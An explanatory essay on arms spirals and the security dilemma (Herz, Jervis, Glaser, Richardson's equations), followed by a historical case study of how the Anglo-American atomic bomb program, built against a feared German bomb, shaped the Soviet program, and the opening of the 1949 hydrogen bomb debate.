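# Weapons Built to Forestall a Rival That Provoked the Rival's Own Program

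## What an arms spiral is and how to tell whether one happened

An arms spiral is a sequence in which each side's arming causes the other to arm more, leaving neither safer. It is also called an action-reaction spiral, and Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, spoke of an "action-reaction phenomenon." The idea is hardest to apply when a government builds a weapon because it fears a rival will have it first. If the rival's leaders later cite that program as the reason for their own, they may be telling the truth, or they may already have been working on the weapon for years.

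Suppose there are two neighboring states, A and B, and neither wants any of the other's land. Scientists in A report that a new kind of missile is possible. A's leaders have no evidence that B is building one, but they cannot rule it out. They think coming second could be fatal, so they fund a program. B's spies find the test site. B's leaders know they plan no attack and cannot see why A would need such a missile, so they start their own program. When A's leaders learn of it, the news seems to prove that their original fear was right. Ten years later both states have the missile, both are poorer, and each would have less warning of an attack than before.

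Real governments have reasoned much like this. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson wrote that Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built a line, and that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the lines would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but he thought that was still better than letting Russia build alone. So he favored building. The memorandum treats a railway as defensive if Britain builds it but offensive if Russia does, and Jervis points out that it omits a fourth case, in which neither side builds.

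### The security dilemma

Herz (1950) named this predicament the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. In Herz's account, groups that live side by side under no common authority each have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins.

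The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at nearly the same idea in 1951 but put more weight on psychology. According to Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Butterfield's "irreducible dilemma" was that one set of leaders cannot enter into the counter-fear of another. Leaders know that their own motives are peaceful and do not grasp how their weapons look to the other side. Butterfield thought statesmen would never overcome this suspicion. Herz disagreed, as Wheeler (2008) notes in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*. Their disagreement matters because a state that stops arming first gains little if its rival cannot trust it.

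Jervis turned the idea into a tool for comparing cases. A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. It can arise without anyone being malicious or mistaken, though it gets worse when leaders do not know that they are in one. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should recall the Biblical line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the rival already knows we are harmless, and so treats any objection to our arms as proof that the rival is an aggressor.

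How much a state would suffer by falling behind also matters. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive some years of inferiority, but if it expects to lose everything, it must act on the first ambiguous sign. Programs to forestall a rival tend to come from governments that believe, rightly or not, that they would lose everything by falling behind.

### Attack, defense and Jervis's four situations

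The dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, and Jervis traces much of the difference to two variables.

One factor is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. For arms competitions, the useful test is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, it can restore its safety with an increase smaller than the rival's. The rival's next increase will be smaller still, and the competition levels off. If it must spend well over a dollar, each round can be larger than the last. Jervis separates this from whether there is an advantage in striking first with the weapons already in hand, which bears more on whether a crisis turns into war.

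The other variable is whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. A fort can't be used to invade another country, but most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, since they covered its advancing troops. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga maintained that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even if the line is blurred, practical people can recognize weapons that fall clearly on one side or the other. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. Where a state can buy protection that is useless for attack, the dilemma nearly disappears, and a state that buys other weapons instead gives warning of its plans.

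Nuclear weapons reverse these labels. Neither superpower could shield its cities from a large attack, so each relied on a retaliatory force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive a first strike and hit back. A missile useful only for retaliation is therefore defensive. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads, is offensive when it guards cities, because a state that could protect its people could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis thought missile submarines came closest to a purely defensive nuclear force. One side's submarine missiles are little use against the other side's submarines, so neither side needs to match the other's numbers.

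Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | The most dangerous situation. States that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. | A security dilemma exists, but a milder one. With moderate demands, both sides can be fairly safe at once. |
| Offensive and defensive weapons differ | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can show their intentions by what they buy, and they get warning of those who buy otherwise. | The safest situation. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

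Jervis places most of history in the upper right. The lower left is mostly hypothetical, and an example would be two powers that rely on missile submarines when submarines have become easy to hunt. Europe before 1914 comes close to the upper left because its leaders expected attack to win quickly and with little loss. Trenches and machine guns then stopped the armies. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the safest of the four situations. Hindsight can therefore mislead when judging a case, because a rival's decision depends less on what a weapon could really do than on what the rival's leaders thought it might do. Even a system that would never have worked can provoke a program against it.

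### A frightened rival or a greedy one

Nearly every argument about arms involves two competing views of the rival. In the spiral model, hostility grows from mutual fear, so threats and build-ups make it worse. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious rather than afraid, so restraint encourages it to go further. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare presents both as theories of error, in which a government picks a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. The mistake is threatening a frightened state in the spiral model and appeasing a confident one in the deterrence model.

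Believers in the spiral model look to 1914, and believers in the deterrence model look to the 1930s. The lesson of the First World War helped to produce the Second. British leaders had concluded that skillful conciliation could have prevented the first war, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and followed a policy that, in Jervis's words, "helped destroy Europe." France had sought a great deal of security in the 1920s, and Jervis suggests that it may have made the opposite mistake by creating needless hostility.

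Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, distinguishes greedy states from frightened ones. A state is greedy, in this sense, if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety, though it may also be worried about its safety. The right policy depends on which kind of rival a state faces. Restraint, or a switch to plainly defensive arms, removes a frightened state's reason for building but makes it easier for a greedy state to expand. A rival that is both greedy and afraid is hard to deal with because the forces that deter it from expanding also make it more afraid. Randall Schweller argues that once a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and the states that arm against it. Glaser disagrees, and the Cold War cases are hard to describe without allowing for some of both motives.

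Governments rarely know what kind of rival they face. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible." Glaser thinks this is a logical error because uncertainty is not evidence. On his view, leaders who have learned nothing new about a rival should not change their estimate of it, and assuming the worst leads to policies that are too provocative.

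Glaser also finds a gap in Jervis's account of why spirals make states less safe. Suppose A builds weapons and B builds enough to restore the balance. A loses the advantage it gained from its build-up, but it is no worse off than before it started, apart from the money it spent. For both to end up less safe, something else has to change, most likely what each believes about the other. In 1997 Andrew Kydd explained how this could happen. If B thinks A might already know that B is harmless, A's build-up looks like a sign of greed, because a state that felt safe would not have needed it. Acheson's remark is the extreme case, in which one side is certain that the other has nothing to fear.

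### Richardson's equations

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson put the spiral into mathematics in 1919, in what Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, counts among the first formal models in political science. Scholars have since tested it against military budgets. It consists of two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The first state's stock of arms is x and the rival's is y, while dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those stocks grow. The term ay is how much the rival's stock speeds up the first state's building, and a measures how strongly the first state reacts. The term mx is how much expense and public resistance slow that building, an effect that increases with the first state's own stock. The last term, g, stands for everything that would make the first state arm even if the rival had no weapons, such as ambition, an old grievance or another enemy.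 For the rival, b, n and h correspond to a, m and g.

The race settles if mn exceeds ab and runs away if ab exceeds mn. Each extra unit of arms the first state adds raises the rival's resting level by b/n, which in turn raises the first state's own resting level by a/m times that amount, or ab/(mn). If that fraction is below one, each round of increases is smaller than the last, which is Jervis's point about reactions smaller than their stimulus. When the race settles, the first state stops at (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and the rival at (mh + bg)/(mn − ab).

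Let m = n = 1, a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10. A unit comes back as a quarter of a unit, and both states settle at 20. (With a = b = 1.5 it would come back as two and a quarter, and nothing in the equations would ever stop the race.) Changing one thing at a time gives these resting levels:

| Change to the example | First state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| First state's own motive falls to 0 (g = 0) | 6.7 | 13.3 |
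| Rival has no motive of its own (h = 0) | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Rival does not react (b = 0) | 15 | 10 |
| Rival does not react and g = 0 | 5 | 10 |

When the first state loses its own motive for arming, the rival cuts its arms by a third. The rival does not disarm completely because it still has its own reasons to arm, and the first state keeps some arms because the rival does. If the rival never reacted to the first state's arms, it stays at 10 whatever the first state does, and the first state gains only savings from restraint.

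The table also separates three cases that people often confuse. If h = 0, the rival builds only because the first state did, so the first program caused the second. If b = 0, the rival would have built the same arsenal anyway. The basic example falls between these, since the rival has 20 units but would have had 10 if the first state had never armed. The first program can also make the rival arm sooner. If time is measured in years and the first state holds a constant 20 units from the moment the rival starts from nothing, the rival reaches 5 units in about 0.3 years, rather than the 0.7 it would have needed if the first state were unarmed.

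Total warheads or budgets alone are not enough to tell whether a spiral happened. For example, two states might ignore each other completely (a = b = 0) but face half the drag of the basic example (m = n = 0.5), with g and h still at 10. Starting from nothing, their stockpiles would follow exactly the same curves as those in the basic example, even though only the states in the basic example are in a spiral.

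The model also reduces arms to a single number, so it cannot show a rival responding with a different weapon. Even whether the rival will build up or cut back can be unclear, as *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) shows with a simple case. Suppose one side's new defenses make each of the other side's weapons 10 percent less effective. The other side now needs more weapons to do the same damage, but that damage costs more, so that side may settle for doing less. Its number of weapons can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how sensitive it is to the price.

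Fearon objects that the states in Richardson's model react automatically and never decide whether to attack. In Fearon's own model, two identical states choose in each period whether to build a unit and whether to go to war. When each cares enough about taking the other's territory and about the future, they build up to the lowest level at which neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, that level is one unit each. At a ratio of 1.5 it is three, at 1.1 it is eleven, and if equal forces are enough to win, the building never stops. Each state knows exactly what the other wants and has, so a build-up does not prove that there was a misunderstanding. Fearon then pairs a greedy state with one that wants only security. The security seeker arms more on average, because a would-be conqueror has little use for an army that cannot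 conquer anything, so counting weapons is a poor way to identify the aggressor.

### Other reasons to build

Each factor that Richardson combined in the terms g and h has its own literature, and each is an alternative explanation for arming that looks like a reaction to a rival.

Most accounts of the domestic causes of a buildup begin with industry and the military services. A shipyard wants orders, an air force wants bombers, and both have allies in the legislature. Jervis notes that even states content with the existing order will find it especially hard to cooperate where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. Because industry and the services benefit from citing the foreign program whether or not it motivated them, their public statements are weak evidence that it did.

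Technical momentum is the tendency of weapons development to continue because of earlier technical progress. Laboratories improve on what they have, use the results of one test to plan the next, and find that designs once too expensive have become affordable. Two countries working from the same physics may then produce similar weapons within a few years of each other, even if neither fears the other.

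Some states build weapons for prestige. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, complaining about small countries that bought great warships for status, though their survival did not depend on a navy as Britain's did: "It is sport to them. It is death to us." A prestige weapon often looks like a copy because the state wants to own what the leading powers own, so the resemblance does not show that the state feared the leading power's weapon.

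Finally, the rival may have been carrying out a plan it already had. This is the simplest alternative and often the easiest to check, since plans leave dated documents, budgets and construction sites.

Domestic causes don't rule out a reaction to a rival. A missile bureau may lobby for funding for ten years without success, then get it a month after the rival's first test. The design and the lobbying were domestic, but the timing of the funding was a reaction to the test, so a historian who insists on a single cause will get the case wrong.

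### Five questions for every case

The cases, which range from the atomic bomb to American and Chinese AI, differ in almost every way, including how much of the record is public. Asking the same five questions about each one makes them comparable.

1. Was the first mover's fear correct? If the rival had no serious program, the first state was racing against its own estimate, and it may have created the competitor it was afraid of. If the fear was right, waiting had a real cost. Judge this separately from whether the fear was reasonable, since leaders act on the intelligence they have at the time.

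2. Was the rival's program already running? A program cannot be the result of one that began after it. It can still grow, speed up or change direction, so the dates that matter include those of the large budget increases and the decision to deploy, along with the date of the first research order.

3. Did the rival's leaders cite the first program in private as well as in public? Blaming the other side is free in a speech. The same reason in a secret memorandum or the minutes of a closed meeting is much stronger evidence, though officials also use foreign threats to win arguments with one another.

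4. Was the response symmetric, asymmetric or absent? A symmetric response answers a weapon by building the same kind of weapon, and an asymmetric response builds a cheaper or different one that defeats it. Asymmetric responses are often the easier ones to trace. A decoy designed to fool a particular interceptor has no purpose without the interceptor, while a rival might have wanted its own copy of a bomb or a missile anyway.

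5. What would probably have happened under restraint? In particular, would unilateral restraint, meaning that one side stops or limits a weapon without waiting for the rival to agree to do the same, have brought a smaller program, a later one, the same one or a bolder one? The answer is always an estimate. Booth and Wheeler remark that historians, with the archives open and plenty of time, still disagree about what past leaders intended. The best evidence comes from the few occasions when a state did stop first and the other side's records show what it did next.

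## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Britain and the United States built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would have it first. Germany never came close to building one. The Soviet Union, their ally in the war against Germany, was the next country to do so. Its spies had reported the British plans almost four years before the first bomb fell on Japan.

### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin. Physicists in several countries soon saw that one splitting atom might set off others in a chain reaction, and that a fast enough chain reaction would be a bomb. Serhii Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how quickly German scientists acted. In the spring of 1939 Paul Harteck of Hamburg told the military authorities that the first country to use the new explosive would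 have "an unsurpassable advantage over others." On April 29 a group of scholars formed the Uranium Club to coordinate research, and in September the army took over the work.

Some Germans were already worried about an American bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, wrote after the war that his government had become interested because it heard that the American military was paying for atomic research. Plokhy points out that Washington had not yet set aside any money for a bomb, so if Heisenberg remembered correctly, Germany was reacting to a program that did not exist.

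Refugee scientists in Britain and America knew Heisenberg's abilities and knew that fission was a German discovery. Many thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and with no evidence either way they assumed that the best German scientists had the full support of German industry. In 1940 two refugees in England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, where others had imagined tons. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, checked their argument and reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds would be enough and that the work would take two or three years. Churchill decided to go ahead based on that report, and Roosevelt heard its findings in October.

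Heisenberg had put the amount at hundreds of tons in December 1939. By the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built the factories for one. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists were not serious, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Holloway has seen one estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the whole German effort.

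The Americans learned late that Germany would not get a bomb. British scientists had realized this by the summer of 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not believe what they did hear. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, sent his own intelligence mission, Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg. He concluded that the Germans had no bomb and would probably not build one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

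The fear of a German bomb was reasonable and partly right in 1939, when Germany had an army project and the United States did not. From 1942 on, the Americans were racing against a German effort that they overestimated.

Work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, did not slow after Goudsmit's discovery. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team there, asked to leave and sailed for England on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

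Rotblat also recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves said this, the American program was aimed at the Soviet Union well before the German threat disappeared. But Rotblat published the story only in 1985, and the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, finds it plausible but a little "too perfect." Wellerstein also reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British pushed Rotblat out because Groves was quarreling with them over foreign scientists on the project.

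Groves's actions in 1945 are better evidence than the remark he may have made at dinner. By then Alsos also had to keep German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands. A uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, lay inside the planned Soviet zone, where American troops could not reach it first. At Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed it on March 15. American forces also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from another area meant for Soviet occupation. Holloway says Soviet intelligence knew about both the bombing and the removal.

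### The Soviet program before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists had thought of a bomb on their own. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. They estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium would make a bomb, in a paper that the war kept out of print. In October 1940 Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, two young physicists in Kharkiv, sent the Defense Commissariat a proposal for a bomb and suggested that it could destroy London or Berlin, but the commissariat's experts rejected the proposal. Maslov made a last appeal in February in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), but leading scientists still thought any practical use of atomic energy was a long way off.

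News from abroad influenced Soviet uranium research even at this stage. In May 1940 a reporter worried about a Nazi bomb published a front-page article in the *New York Times* about uranium research at Columbia University and in Germany. A Russian historian at Yale mailed it to his father, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Vernadsky and two colleagues then wrote to the Soviet deputy premier that scientists in England, the United States and Germany were "feverishly working" on the problem (quoted by the economist Vladimir Shamberg in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001). By the end of July the Academy of Sciences had a uranium commission.

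The German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all of this work. The MAUD report reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in London that autumn, and nobody acted on it. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report to make the Soviet Union waste resources.

The next warning came in 1942, when Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a secret weapon and wrote to Stalin that it would be a disaster if other countries had it first. The Americans' silence was meant to keep their results from Germany, as Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in America, had been urging since 1939. Shamberg doubts that Flerov's letter was decisive, because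 spies were already sending similar reports.

Stalin signed a directive to study a uranium bomb on September 28, 1942, after receiving information about German work on one. In February 1943 the State Defense Committee, the small wartime cabinet he led, formally established the project. Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, became its scientific director and head of a new laboratory in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. In April 1944 the laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Kurchatov doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to matter in the war.

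Kurchatov's best information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. Fuchs reported that plutonium, the artificial element the Americans were making in reactors, splits on its own so readily that a bomb must use explosives to squeeze it very quickly, a method called implosion. Kurchatov's team had no plutonium, so it could not have measured this. In June 1945 Fuchs described the American plutonium bomb in detail.

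Yet the Soviet effort stayed small. In April 1945 the country's uranium mines had 565 workers, and donkeys carried some of the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. In May Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the project and to add 400 people, including support staff, to Kurchatov's laboratory.

### Potsdam and the order of August 20, 1945

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Those present disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter said he just nodded. Three Soviet officials at Potsdam (Zhukov, Molotov and Gromyko) later wrote that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project, because the Americans would otherwise use the bomb to shape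 the peace.

These accounts come from memoirs, and Stalin's actions in the following days only weakly support them. He left the date for attacking Japan unchanged after Truman's remark, although he would have lost the territory his allies had promised him if Japan had surrendered quickly. After the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, he moved the attack up by 48 hours. Holloway infers that the city's destruction shocked Stalin in a way that Truman's remark had not.

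Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the secret *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945, Wilson Center). It put all atomic work under a Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria. The members included the head of state planning, the party secretary Georgi Malenkov, and only two physicists, Kurchatov and Peter Kapitsa. Their task ranged from research and uranium prospecting, including deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, to the "production of an atomic bomb." A new First Main Directorate, headed by Boris Vannikov, until then the munitions commissar, was to run the laboratories and factories.

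Stalin also removed the ordinary limits on money and oversight. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and no other agency could interfere with it or ask about its work without special permission. He gave the committee ten days to recommend which institutes and factories it should take over, and told Beria to organize more spying on foreign atomic bombs. The order does not explain its purpose or mention Hiroshima or the United States, so the case that it was a reaction rests on its date, on what Stalin told people around him, and on how much the effort grew. The figures in this comparison come from Holloway and Shamberg.

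| | Before Hiroshima | After Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| People in the whole project | About 1,000 or fewer in early 1945 | More than 600,000 in 1951 |
| Uranium mining and prospecting | 565 mine workers in April 1945 | More than 300,000 people in 1951, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe |
| Character of the work | Mostly laboratory research | Reactors, enrichment plants, a weapons laboratory and more than 200,000 people in construction |

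Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the war and the west of the country was in ruins, but officials now called the bomb "Problem Number One" in their internal papers.

The Soviet program's main shortage was uranium. Khariton had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but in 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their own zone of Germany. Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on December 25, 1946, and a reactor for producing plutonium followed in June 1948. He and Khariton copied the American plutonium bomb design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They tested the bomb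 on August 29, 1949, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, comparable to the bombs dropped on Japan. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947, but the test still shocked Washington.

### Warnings and the attempt at international control

During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr described sending Roosevelt a memorandum in July 1944 and talking with him at length that August. He wanted the wartime allies to consult early about controlling the new weapon, and he thought the shared danger might help them trust each other on other matters. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea the next month. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that the suggestion of informing the world was "not accepted" and calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Soviet agents had been informing Moscow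 for three years by then, so the secrecy did more to damage trust than to keep Stalin from learning about the bomb.

A second warning came from the Manhattan Project's own laboratory in Chicago, where a committee under the physicist James Franck finished *The Franck Report* (1945) on June 11. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text. The report argued against a surprise attack on Japan, warning that if the United States used the bomb first, it would "precipitate the race for armaments" and spoil the chance of an agreement on control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted this passage in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020). Even if a race was coming anyway, the report argued, using the bomb would give it a "flying start," and a country that was ahead should want to delay the start for as long as possible. The committee expected that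 other countries might have bombs within ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, four years after the report.

The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had recommended telling Stalin about it before its use, but Truman made only a vague remark to him at Potsdam. Holloway finds that between Hiroshima and June 1946, Washington and Moscow did not discuss what the bomb meant for the two countries, beyond making arrangements to set up a UN commission.

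The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous activities itself, such as producing material for bombs, and leave the safe ones to individual countries. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan on December 30, five days after Kurchatov's reactor started, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go into effect without Soviet consent.

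Each government asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its arsenal, and the United States would have had to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. But the order of steps may not be why Baruch's plan failed. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, relates that Stalin suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent and would have refused even if Baruch had left the veto alone.

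### What Hiroshima changed

The Soviet program was almost three years old when the United States bombed Hiroshima, so the bombing did not cause it. The American program was not its only cause either. In Shamberg's view, Britain, the United States and later the Soviet Union began their work because they feared that German physicists would build a bomb first.

Soviet leaders made the project a high priority when they saw that the American bomb worked and that the United States was willing to use it. Knowing that the American program existed had moved them very little while Beria thought the reports might be a trick. The best evidence is the project's request for only a few hundred people in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov already knew a great deal about the American bomb. The project later employed hundreds of thousands. Peace alone cannot easily explain that growth, because Germany surrendered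 in the same month as the request.

Stalin hid his reaction to the American bomb in public. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, though building one was then the Soviet state's first priority. Because he played down the American program in his public statements, it is hard to dismiss it as an excuse for the Soviet one.

Exactly what Stalin feared is less certain. Shamberg writes that he felt exposed to American blackmail and possibly to a nuclear strike. Holloway thinks he feared atomic diplomacy, meaning American use of the nuclear monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. In Holloway's view, Stalin did not expect a war soon, since the United States was sending its soldiers home. The fear of atomic diplomacy had some basis, because James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb for political pressure, though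 the administration never worked out a clear strategy for doing so.

Holloway is fairly sure that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway. "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb," he writes in a passage quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). In July 1945, before Hiroshima, Stalin told the Chinese envoy T. V. Soong that Germany and Japan would rise again, and he expected another world war in perhaps twenty or thirty years. He was also investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines. Richardson's equations represent this motive with the term h, the part of a state's arming that does not depend on the rival's weapons. But expecting a war in twenty years is a reason for steady work, and does not explain why a ruined country would spare no expense to have a bomb by 1947.

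Holloway's answer also assumes that the United States had the bomb, since he says the danger for Stalin was "the American monopoly of the bomb." Other writers disagree sharply about what would have happened without an American bomb. A. M. Petrosyants, a senior figure in the Soviet project, claimed in 1995 that Soviet scientists would have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded. Shamberg attributes this claim to patriotism, and thinks that without the war and the German threat, perhaps nobody would have built the bomb in the twentieth century. The prewar record supports his doubts about Petrosyants's claim, since the Soviet authorities had turned down every bomb proposal they received. His guess about a century without the bomb is much harder to defend, given how many physicists had recognized by 1940 that a bomb might be possible.

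The American program also affected the date and design of the first Soviet bomb, which was almost a copy of the American one. The best estimates are that without intelligence, the first Soviet test would have come in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) estimates that spying saved between six months and two years. Nobody has a comparable figure for the effect of Hiroshima, but the Soviet project was still mostly laboratory work in May 1945 and could not have produced a bomb in four years without the factories built after the bombing.

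If the Americans had stopped in December 1944, when Rotblat left, the Soviet project would probably have continued, since Beria had just taken it over and it was beginning to move faster. The most likely result seems to be a smaller and later Soviet program, because there would have been no American monopoly to break and no ruined city to prove that the reports were true. But Stalin might have taken the chance to get ahead, and nothing in his record rules that out.

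Openness was the milder alternative. When Holloway began his book, he shared Bohr's view that the two sides might have treated the bomb as a common danger. By the end, he thought Stalin would never have seen it that way. He still believes Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that both countries were working on the bomb and would have to discuss it after the war. That might have made the bomb less damaging to relations between the two countries, although Holloway concedes that Stalin could have taken such a statement as a threat.

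## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, and within weeks several American scientists and officials called for a much bigger bomb in reply. Neither government had yet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. American physicists had worked on the theory at low priority since 1942, and a small Soviet group had been studying it since 1946, helped by designs that Fuchs passed on.

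### A bomb with no upper limit

A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, chiefly deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Deuterium is cheap, and once designers can ignite it, they can make the explosion bigger by adding more.

The "Super," the weapon Americans were discussing in 1949, would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the roughly 20-kiloton bombs dropped on Japan. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.) The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds, because much of the blast goes upward, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful devastates about 100 times the area. The largest bombs then under discussion would devastate about 1,000 square miles, more than three times the land area of New York City.

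### The American debate

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had promoted the hydrogen bomb for years. In the fall of 1949 his allies included Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons work. They argued, according to the physicist Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the Soviets were bound to succeed eventually, so not building the bomb meant at best becoming a second-class power and at worst surrendering.

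The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on October 29 and 30, and all eight members present advised against it, though they put the chance of having the bomb within five years at better than even. They still favored more atomic bombs for battlefield use and a test of "boosting," in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

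Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex urging the United States to renounce the Super without conditions. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide." They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the existing atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as the Super. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example, but the rest of their case did not depend on Moscow following it. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer confirmed in 1954 that the annex opposed the program itself, not just a crash effort.

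In a minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The pledge needed no inspectors because nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and Fermi and Rabi thought the United States would very probably detect a test. If another country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic stockpile. The pledge thus avoided the question of who should take the first risk, which had divided the American and Soviet governments over Baruch's plan. But boosted bombs also burn fusion fuel, so the two sides would still have had to agree on how to distinguish a boosted bomb from the forbidden weapon.

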